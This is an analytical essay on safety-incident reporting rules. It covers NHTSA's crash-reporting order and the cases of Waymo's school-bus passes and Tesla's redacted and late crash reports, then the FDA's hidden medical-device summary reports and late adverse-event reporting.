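NHTSA argued that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies contacted the agency directly after a serious crash anyway. Duplicate reports added little information and sometimes confused investigators, who could not always tell that two reports described the same crash. The agency also said that reports of minor collisions seldom contained anything it could act on.

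A Waymo robotaxi's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica supports the argument about deadlines. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency on the day of the crash, 23 January 2026. The required report arrived on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation that day. But no rule required Waymo to contact the agency on the first day, and Cruise's early briefing in 2023 had shown that a prompt call can convey little.

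Some companies had told NHTSA that the one-day deadline led to inaccurate reports, and Cruise filed its first report within a day. Under the current five-day rule, that report would have been due on 7 October, the day after Forbes revealed the dragging. It seems unlikely that Cruise would still have left the dragging out. But its ten-day update omitted it even though the Forbes story was already public, so a longer deadline helps only if someone uses the time to check the report.

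Dropping the monthly "nothing to report" report seems the most doubtful of the changes. NHTSA treated it as paperwork, but it meant that a company that had hidden a crash had to make a false written statement to the agency. Now it can just file nothing. The rule on duplicates has a milder version of the same problem. A software supplier and a fleet operator may know different things about one crash, and the supplier now has to report only if its information is materially different from the operator's. It can hardly judge that without seeing the operator's report, whose narrative may be confidential.

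NHTSA estimates that the whole industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319, at a cost of about $2.4 million. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, thinks this is far too low because the estimate allows two hours for each report filed and no time for reviewing crashes that turn out not to need a report. Manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules between 2018 and 2022, and the association says its members have to keep checking such material in case a driver assistance system was on. The objection has some merit, but the association proposes ending the reporting of driver assistance crashes altogether, even though it says that about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered hands-on steering assistance. NHTSA refused, saying that these reports had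 contributed to numerous investigations.

### Expiry, renewal and a permanent rule

The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it requires companies to keep reporting until April 2028 unless NHTSA replaces it sooner. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect this information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid control number. The office gave a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. NHTSA published its first notice about renewing it on 4 March 2026, two days before the three years ended.

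In late May the agency asked for three more years of approval. Its notice calls the request a "reinstatement", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed, though a supporting document calls it an extension of a current approval. If the approval had lapsed, a company that failed to report during the weeks without it might have a defence.

NHTSA had received 14 comments by then, four of them from the same man. Most supported the renewal but asked for changes. The agency made no changes, saying it had found the right balance between information and burden.

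NHTSA has been slow to write a permanent regulation. While the one-day deadline was still in force, the law firm Honigman reported that the agency planned to publish a proposal that November and was considering requiring companies to report a wider range of incidents, as well as fleet size and miles driven. In May 2026 the agency was still "planning" the rule. A regulation would settle one of the carmakers' complaints, that a duty covering most new cars should go through the normal rule-making process. It would also be harder to change than the order, which NHTSA has amended three times.

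### Why nobody can rank companies by their crash counts

A company may file many reports because its software is dangerous, its fleet is large, or its cars reliably report their own crashes. The published data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The simplest gap is mileage. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so ten crashes in a month could come from 50,000 miles or from eight million. When NHTSA refused to add mileage in 2026, it said that the order was an early-warning system for defects, not a scorecard, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. Collecting mileage might be a lot of work for driver assistance in private cars, but that is a weak argument against requiring it from robotaxi companies, which could report one more number a month with little effort. NHTSA itself wrote in October 2025 that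 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and it had already made Cruise report its mileage regularly as part of their settlement.

Companies also differ in how many of their own crashes they hear about. Suppose two carmakers' driver assistance systems are each on during 100 reportable crashes. One carmaker gets a signal whenever an airbag fires, and reports 90. The other relies on customer complaints, and many customers never mention that the system was on, so it reports 20. The first carmaker then looks four and a half times as dangerous in the public data. Robotaxi companies should have much better coverage than either, since they monitor their own fleets closely.

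Consumer Reports (2026) cites the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two fatal crashes that Ford learned of late. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. It learned of the crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when the board's investigators contacted it. Because the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, Ford could still have filed both reports on time.

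Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes whenever they have the technical means to receive data from their cars. NHTSA replied that notice already covers information from any source, not just data from the car. That is true, but it does not address crashes that the company has not learned of from any source. A company can still reduce the number of crashes it has to report by not collecting the data, and a reporting rule should not reward that.

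Trends over time are also unreliable, because the June 2025 changes removed some crashes from the data and companies have sometimes recorded driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or vice versa.

NHTSA checks the crash reports it receives against police files, news stories and consumer complaints. Injury researchers use overlapping sources like these to estimate how many cases are missing, a method called capture–recapture. NHTSA's May 2026 notice does not give the number of unreported crashes its checks have found. Outsiders would find the comparison harder, because the public data omit the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number, and a police file may not show whether driver assistance was on. Commenters, including state transport departments, raised the confidentiality of the reports and the difficulty of verifying them. NHTSA answered that federal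 law forbids it to share the confidential parts even with state governments.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus was stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and students were getting off. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its left side. It hit nothing, so Waymo had no crash to report. NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report. Michigan Public (2025) reported that WXIA, a local television station, had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus.

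NHTSA's investigation notices state what prompted each investigation. A report under the order prompted the one about the child in Santa Monica. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice about the Atlanta bus, cites "Media Reports" and lists no incidents from the manufacturer. The investigators thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

The school district in Austin, Texas, soon had a list of 19 cases of robotaxis passing its school buses while the stop arm was extended. At least some of its buses carry cameras that photograph such vehicles, which gave the district a good second source of evidence. In one case a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed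 Waymo to ask whether it would comply with that request, had a fix, and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. It had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. An August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software then sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the way and made it drive on. Waymo had installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November.

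Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) begins its chronology with the company's own monitoring, which detected a car passing a bus on 22 September. That was the date of the Atlanta incident, but the descriptions differ enough that it may have been another car. In October, engineers investigated "increased rates" of such events. Waymo must therefore have been counting them, but the report gives neither a total nor a rate. It mentions 12 citations and says there were no collisions. It leaves out the television footage, NHTSA's investigation and the Austin district's list. NHTSA already knew about those, so the serious omission is the total, which only Waymo could supply.

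NHTSA has pointed out that manufacturers must report safety defects whether or not there has been a crash, and Waymo's recall fell under that separate duty. But the duty begins when the company decides that it has a defect. Waymo decided on 30 October to change the software but did not decide on a recall until 2 December, eight days after the agency asked about one. In the meantime, its Safety Board received figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

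Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether its signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Correcting how the car handles priority vehicles could not have prevented the worker's wrong answer, so a repeat incident does not by itself prove that the November software failed.

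On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Some commenters had asked NHTSA that spring to make companies report near misses. Seven months into the school bus investigation, the agency declined because of the extra burden. A near-miss rule might not have caught every case, since a robotaxi can pass a bus illegally with no child nearby. A duty to report traffic violations would fit these cases better, and NHTSA's settlement with Cruise already included one.

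Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks the number of incidents from Waymo, and the overall total, as confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but citations depend on a camera or a police officer catching the car. The public still does not know how many incidents Waymo's own monitoring caught.

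## Tesla's redacted and late crash reports

Most of the driver-assistance crash reports that NHTSA receives come from Tesla. By August 2025 the company accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported crashes, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation that the electric-vehicle news site began in September 2026, puts Tesla's total at nearly 4,000, or about 85% of the industry's reports. Tesla has three fields withheld as confidential business information on virtually all of its reports: the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

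The large share does not show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous. NHTSA notes that Tesla has the largest fleet of such cars, and Electrek, which is otherwise critical of the company, believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance on than anyone else's. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company, so it may well learn of a larger proportion of its crashes than its competitors do of theirs.

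Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot mainly steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also makes turns and handles junctions. Both are Level 2, so the driver must supervise at all times. Electrek (2026) cites the spread of FSD as the most likely cause of a recent surge in reported crashes, but without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can distinguish FSD crashes from Autopilot ones. The public file also lists the severity of most Tesla crashes as "Unknown".

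### What NHTSA sees and what the public sees

Tesla's redactions apply only to the public file. NHTSA gets the full report, although a full report is still much less than Tesla has.

| Information about a crash | NHTSA | The public |
|---|---|---|
| City, month, time, type of road, vehicle model, speed before the crash | Yes | Yes |
| Whether Tesla has confirmed that the system was on | Yes | Yes |
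| Which kinds of data Tesla holds, such as video | Yes | Yes |
| Exact location | Yes | No, NHTSA withholds it on privacy grounds |
| Narrative, software version, operating area | Yes | No, Tesla claims confidentiality |
| The video and vehicle data themselves | If it asks | No |

When NHTSA investigated whether cars running FSD were breaking traffic laws, it drew on 14 reports filed under the crash-reporting order, along with 62 complaints and 4 media reports. But the agency sometimes needs more than the reporting form provides. In March 2026 it asked Tesla for further data on eight crashes that the company had already reported. Six days later, the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of Tesla's answer from the public (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Tesla had made a similar request in 2025, after NHTSA asked about its new robotaxi service. The company answered in meetings,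 and Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version of the answer was available.

An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Tesla's narratives are thorough or as thin as Cruise's first report on the San Francisco crash. According to Torque News, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that the redactions might cover more than genuine business secrets.

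### Matching the reports to news stories

Electrek has tried to get around the redactions by linking entries in the public file to fatal crashes in the local news. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take a fatal Tesla crash from the file and note the city, month, vehicle, type of road and speed.
2. Convert the time, which Tesla logs in Coordinated Universal Time, to local time.
3. Look for a news story about a fatal crash in that place and month, and compare the time with the one police gave.
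4. Check that no other crash there that month fits.
5. Ask the police for their records, including whether Tesla gave them raw data or only its own interpretation of the data.

A fatal crash in Moraine, Ohio, is a strong match for one of Tesla's reports. A vehicle killed a 55-year-old motorcyclist at an intersection there at about 8:15 p.m., according to police. Tesla reported a fatal collision with a motorcycle in Moraine in the same month, at 00:09 universal time, which is 8:09 p.m. locally. Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in the town that month. If the records described unrelated crashes, and crashes were spread evenly over the day, the chance of the times agreeing this closely would be less than 1%.

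By 15 October 2026, Electrek had identified nine fatal crashes from Tesla's reports. News coverage had described all nine as ordinary accidents, without mentioning driver assistance. In Clute, Texas, a 23-year-old man died when his car left the road, and police suspected a medical episode. Tesla reported that the driver-assistance system was on and the car was traveling at 104 mph, a speed Electrek could not find anywhere else in the public record.

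Perhaps the most useful matches are two crashes that happened weeks apart in Florida and Arizona. In each, a Model 3 was stopped in a live motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. Florida troopers said they could not explain why the car there had stopped. According to Tesla's reports, driver assistance was on in both cars. A software fault may have stopped them, or they may have stopped because their drivers had become unresponsive. The narratives might show which. Without the matching, few people would have had reason to connect the two deaths.

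The method can match a report to the wrong crash. The public file gives the month and time of day of each crash but not the day. For the crash in Pattonsburg, Missouri, Electrek compared the time in Tesla's report with the time when troopers were working at the scene, which is a looser test than comparing it with the time of the crash. The check that no other crash fits would miss any crash that the local news didn't cover. Even the Moraine match is uncertain, because news outlets called the vehicle a sedan, while Tesla's report lists a Model X, which is an SUV. A reporter may have used the wrong word, but the news stories do not establish that the vehicle was a Tesla.

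A correct match also gives little evidence of the cause. Electrek explains that "Verified Engaged", the label on most of the nine reports, means Tesla has confirmed from the car's data that driver assistance was active. But the order covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may have switched it off before the crash. The driver may also have been pressing the accelerator. Electrek infers from a left turn in one case and a stop sign in another that the software was FSD rather than Autopilot. That inference is reasonable, but the withheld version number would show which software was running.

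It is also impossible to calculate a rate from these nine crashes, because Electrek could match them only when they killed someone and made the news. Comparing news reports with the federal file is more useful for checking whether crashes are missing from it. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, had been in the news but wasn't in the file, then found it in the next monthly release. A crash that never appeared would be stronger evidence of a gap than anything in the file itself.

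### Tesla's case for confidentiality

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the withheld fields, and Tesla joined the case to oppose their release. Electrek's *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’ if its self-driving crash data* reports that Eddie Gates, a Tesla engineering director, told the court that competitors could use the data to compare software versions and track how fast Tesla was improving. He said they could also learn how Tesla finds and examines crashes, and copy its methods. The Post's lawyers replied that the version number can hardly be a secret when every driver can see it in the car.

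Gates's argument is strongest for the version field. A rival that knew the version in every crash could count crashes per version and chart Tesla's progress. But a safety researcher would want the same chart, and a prospective buyer might too. The argument seems weaker for narratives, because a competitor would learn very little from reading that a car left the road and hit a tree.

On 25 March 2026 a federal judge in Washington mostly sided with Tesla. According to the summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), she held that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and software versions but had not justified withholding the operating-area field, because it was still in dispute whether releasing it would do harm. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports the same outcome. Six months later Electrek still listed the operating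 area among the fields Tesla has withheld.

The court's reasoning makes such redactions hard to challenge for two reasons. First, the court considered how Tesla itself treats the information, not industry practice, so it made no difference that GM and Toyota publish their narratives. Second, it gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests and that Tesla had come to rely on this. The second reason is somewhat circular, because the more often an agency agrees to keep a company's reports secret, the stronger the company's claim to secrecy becomes. A regulator that wants public narratives would do better to say so in the rule, before companies file any reports.

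Tesla does not keep information about every crash private. In June 2026, one of its cars hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, and federal investigators opened a case (*Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency*, Claims Journal, 2026). Details that helped Tesla came out, and Electrek complains that the company could point to the fact that the driver had overridden the system. In 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board removed Tesla from a crash investigation for releasing information about it. A few such releases probably do not defeat a legal claim that Tesla customarily keeps this material private, but they are a good example of selective evidence.

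Tesla's published safety statistics have a similar problem. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that Tesla counts crashes in its own cars only if an airbag fired, then compares the total with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many more crashes lead to a tow than set off an airbag, so Tesla's cars look safer than they would in a like-for-like comparison. Outsiders could make a fairer comparison if they had mileage data and knew the severity of each reported crash and the software version the car was running.

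### The robotaxi narratives

Tesla also runs robotaxis, whose crashes it reports to NHTSA under automated driving systems. For most of a year it withheld the narratives in these reports too, and Electrek found no other robotaxi operator that did so. In May 2026 Tesla refiled all its older robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claim, which let the public read what had happened in 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), it is not clear why Tesla stopped withholding them. Less than two months earlier, Tesla had won the right in court to keep its driver-assistance narratives secret, so the court had not required the change.

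Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises each narrative. In eight of the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. In five, the software drove into something stationary: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Two others involved a dog and a punctured tyre.

Tesla had the most reason to hide the remaining two crashes. In each, the robotaxi was stuck, and a remote operator took over and crashed it, once into a metal fence at 8 mph and once into a construction barricade at 9 mph. No one could have learned of the operators' role from a count of crashes, because the form recorded both as collisions with fixed objects while the automated system was in use.

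Tesla redacted the narratives of all its crashes, including eight that made it look like the victim, whereas economic models of disclosure predict that a company will show its mild incidents and hide its bad ones. A blanket policy protects a company better than a selective one because nobody can infer anything about a particular crash from its missing narrative. But it also let critics assume the worst, for almost a year, about crashes that turned out to be mostly minor.

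Tesla has kept publishing these narratives. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more reports from the summer, including one in which a remote operator in Houston drove a car onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes a September 2026 report's narrative about a robotaxi in Dallas that hit a pothole with two riders on board, one of whom said they had sought medical care. Publishing the narratives has not obviously helped competitors, though a few dozen would reveal less than several thousand. Tesla still withholds the narratives for driver-assistance crashes, which include the fatal ones.

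### Reports filed months late

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting, titled *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The agency had noticed that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of the crashes were serious enough that the rules at the time required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of them. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others a few at a time. It told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem (NHTSA, 2025).

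NHTSA's first detailed set of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), is dated 25 September and lists 123 suspect reports, about one in twenty of those Tesla had filed by then. Many of the reference numbers are consecutive or nearly so, as they would be if Tesla had filed the reports together.

Whether Tesla broke the rule depends on when it had notice of each crash. A report filed months after a crash could still be on time if the car never sent its data. Tesla would have a much weaker defence if the data were already on its servers and nobody had looked at them, because the order counts the vehicle's own data as a source of notice. NHTSA therefore asked for the date of notice in every case. Some of Tesla's forms gave the source of notice as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what that meant and when an employee first heard of the crash.

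The questions also suggest several separate faults: interruptions to Tesla's databases since August 2021, faulty communication parts in the cars, and data sources that were not flagging crashes as intended, which Tesla realised before going back to search "older data". Honda gave a similar explanation for the gaps in its early-warning reports. Such explanations are often true, but a company that loses track of its crashes benefits until someone notices, so it has less reason to look for this kind of fault than for one that costs it money.

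NHTSA had also received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD on that the company never reported. Its September letter asked for a list of all such cases. A new version of the letter, dated 10 October, replaced this request with questions about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not corroborate, and why it had not reported one crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in The Independent. It also moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November. The narrower questions will be easier for Tesla to answer but are less likely to reveal how many crashes Tesla has not reported.

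Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November with its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which asks NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argues that the answers would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how it investigates crashes, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. It also cites the agency's long history of treating such information as confidential, which helped Tesla in court four months later.

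The public can therefore read NHTSA's questions but not Tesla's answers. Electrek still described the inquiry as open in autumn 2026, more than a year after it began. If NHTSA finds violations, the cap on penalties could, unusually, limit the fine. At the maximum daily rate, penalties for 123 reports that were each 90 days late would total about $309 million, more than twice the cap.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

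A Florida lawsuit shows what can happen when someone can check a company's statement that it has no data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash happened two years before NHTSA's reporting order, so the order did not require Tesla to report it. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family had to get the evidence through the courts.

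The plaintiffs wanted the car computer's record of the crash, which would show what Autopilot had detected and done in the final seconds. Tesla said it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported after the trial that the plaintiffs had recovered a chip from the wrecked car and hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, to decode it. After he found the crash data on the chip, Tesla acknowledged in court that it had held the data on its own servers all along. It said it had made a mistake and had not meant to hide anything.

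That explanation may be true, since the late-report inquiry suggests that Tesla sometimes loses track of crash data it has received. But the plaintiffs could disprove the original statement only because the chip had survived and they could get access to it. Regulators seldom have a surviving chip or access to one. Companies report on NHTSA's form which data are available, but the form gives the agency no way to check. A duty to preserve crash data would help only if the company also had to search its servers properly before saying it had no data.

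On 1 August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Of this, $200 million was punitive damages and the rest was Tesla's share of the compensation. The jury held the driver mainly responsible. This was a product-liability case about Autopilot, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed evidence.

Tesla first asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

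Several business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, support the appeal. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. In a July 2026 brief, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla would still owe about $170 million under that limit, including about $43 million in compensation.

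## Medical device reports: hidden summaries and missed deadlines

NHTSA's crash-reporting order dates from 2021. American medical device makers have had to report on their own products for about four decades, so there is much more to learn from their record. Congress laid the basis for the duty in 1976, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first reporting rule in September 1984. The agency now receives more than two million reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Schneider (2025) notes in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that over 95% of them come from manufacturers.

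A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody, if the same malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone were it to happen again. That is a near-miss rule, which NHTSA declined to adopt for automated vehicles in 2026. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the main duties:

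| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
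| Hospital or nursing home | Summary of the past year's reports | FDA | 1 January |

A manufacturer has 30 days to report an event after becoming aware of it "from any source", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the online text of the regulation. The report must include everything reasonably known to the company, according to *Attachment C*, an FDA guide for its inspectors.

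Hospitals could be a good second source, but the rules make little use of them. A hospital reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, which then decides whether the event is reportable, and hospitals need not report malfunctions. The FDA can at least compare hospitals' yearly summaries with the manufacturers' reports on deaths and injuries.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which has been public since 1999. Surgeons and hospital engineers use it to check whether a device has a history of failures.

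### Exemptions from public reporting

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler locked up. These staplers cut and seal tissue in one movement, and a patient can bleed to death if the seal fails on a major blood vessel. Kwazneski looked for similar failures in MAUDE and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

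KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* gave the explanation in March 2019. The FDA had allowed some manufacturers to send reports of injuries and malfunctions to a separate internal database, a practice it called alternative summary reporting. In 2016, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

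The programme began as a way to cope with too much reporting. According to Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, scandals over under-reporting had led to criminal penalties for device companies, and about 15 staff then had to review thousands of reports every month. Many were nearly identical, and Kessler called reading them one by one "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies instead send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could scan for new problems or sudden increases in old ones. Companies still had to report deaths individually to MAUDE, with a narrow exception for certain heart valves.

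The FDA gave a similar justification in public. In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the head of its device centre, wrote that the exemptions covered well-known risks, which the product's labelling often already described, and that summaries let reviewers spend their time on risks they understood less well. The agency granted 108 exemptions to individual manufacturers from 1997 onwards. Companies that filed summaries included LifeScan, which makes blood glucose meters, the stapler maker Covidien, now part of Medtronic, and the breast implant makers Allergan, Mentor and Sientra. Ethicon, the other large stapler maker, said it had not used the exemption.

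The case for summaries is reasonable, but it does not explain why the public could not read them. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA said companies had not submitted them in a format compatible with its public database, MAUDE. That would keep the spreadsheets out of MAUDE, but the agency could have posted them on a separate page, as it eventually did.

The programme was obscure rather than strictly secret. Kessler recalled that the FDA published the list of exempted devices when reporting began in 2000. Lori Brown, an FDA official, mentioned the programme in a 2004 journal article on staplers. But Robert Califf, FDA commissioner until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of it. Neither had the device experts at ECRI, a non-profit organisation that advises hospitals on equipment safety.

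This kind of gap is harder to notice than Tesla's redactions, which anyone who opens NHTSA's file can see. A surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE saw a short list of failures, as they would have for a safe product. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said that sales representatives could print out the public reports and show them to doctors. Those reports would all be true, but they would be selective evidence, and the regulator had helped decide which ones were public.

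In 2017 the FDA withdrew most of the exemptions and began requiring a "companion" report in MAUDE giving the number of events in each quarterly summary. Covidien's reports then became public, but in a category where a surgeon might not look. MAUDE showed only 79 reports for staplers in 2018, while Medtronic's reports on staples, a separate product category, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018.

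### Single reports covering hundreds of patients

Alternative summary reporting was one of several exemptions. Another let companies combine injuries alleged in lawsuits into a single MAUDE report and send the details to the FDA in a spreadsheet. One report on pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, covered 1,175 injuries. Eight mesh makers reported nearly 12,000 injuries this way in 2017.

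The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot received the same exemption. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins pointed out that the company was reporting very few injuries. Within months, the FDA allowed the company to file one report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some of them dating back to 2004. Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer using MAUDE to write software that detects errors in robotic surgery, did not know about the exemption, and the 1,400 injuries would have counted as one in her data.

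A further exemption covered deaths that medical societies record in their own registries. From 2016, Edwards Lifesciences used it to report more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve. The company said this avoided duplicates, and that the FDA had required the registry to follow every patient with the valve. Such a registry may well have better coverage than voluntary complaints. But an FDA spokeswoman said registry data often lacked the detail the agency wants in a death report, and confirmed that the FDA had created the exemption without public notice.

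### What the FDA released in 2019

KFF Health News found the exemptions by searching public records for passing references to them and then questioning the FDA for months. One of its document requests had an estimated wait of 22 months. KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA* reports that researchers called for the full data after the story appeared, but that the FDA commissioner had no immediate plans to release them. The agency first ended summary reports for breast implants, as Abernethy and Shuren announced. In June 2019 it ended the whole programme, revoked the last 13 exemptions and posted the reports from 1999 onwards.

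KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the release. The FDA now puts the total at more than 6 million. The largest groups, along with the staplers that had prompted the investigation, were:

| Device | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 |
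| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 |

Glucose meters and dental implants made up almost 80% of the total. Millions of people use them, and many of the meter reports were about a wrong message on the screen or a loss of power. This supports the FDA's case that reviewing each report individually was a poor use of 15 people's time. Staplers are a counterexample, because the FDA knew that they misfired, but the exemption kept surgeons from learning how often, which they needed to know.

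The database also contained 176 deaths. About two-thirds fell under the heart-valve exception, but 59 should not have been there. The FDA said it contacted manufacturers when it spotted such a case, and that some of these cases were errors. KFF Health News found that only eight of the 59 appeared to have been revised. Medtronic said one death, reported in 2018 in connection with an insulin pump, was due to a stroke and pneumonia.

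The FDA had held the stapler figures for nearly 20 years. It began reviewing stapler safety soon after the first story ran, and by October 2021 it had moved the devices into a stricter regulatory class. The timing suggests that a regulator is more likely to act on a full record when outsiders can also read it, though the FDA might have acted anyway.

### How many reports arrive late

The summaries kept information only from the public, but late reports leave the FDA uninformed as well. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) published the main study of late reports, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, in *The BMJ*. For manufacturers' initial reports to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

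The sample contained 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. Everhart and colleagues found the following:

| Time from company's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the company's dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were definitely late, two-thirds of them by more than five months. The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with a figure of over 1.2 million late reports, but this includes the undated reports, some of which were surely on time. Of the dated reports, 16% were late.

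Companies filed 7% of death reports late (1,004 of 13,587), compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But reports on the highest-risk class of device were late more often than those on the lowest-risk class (22.4% compared with 6.9%, among reports with valid dates).

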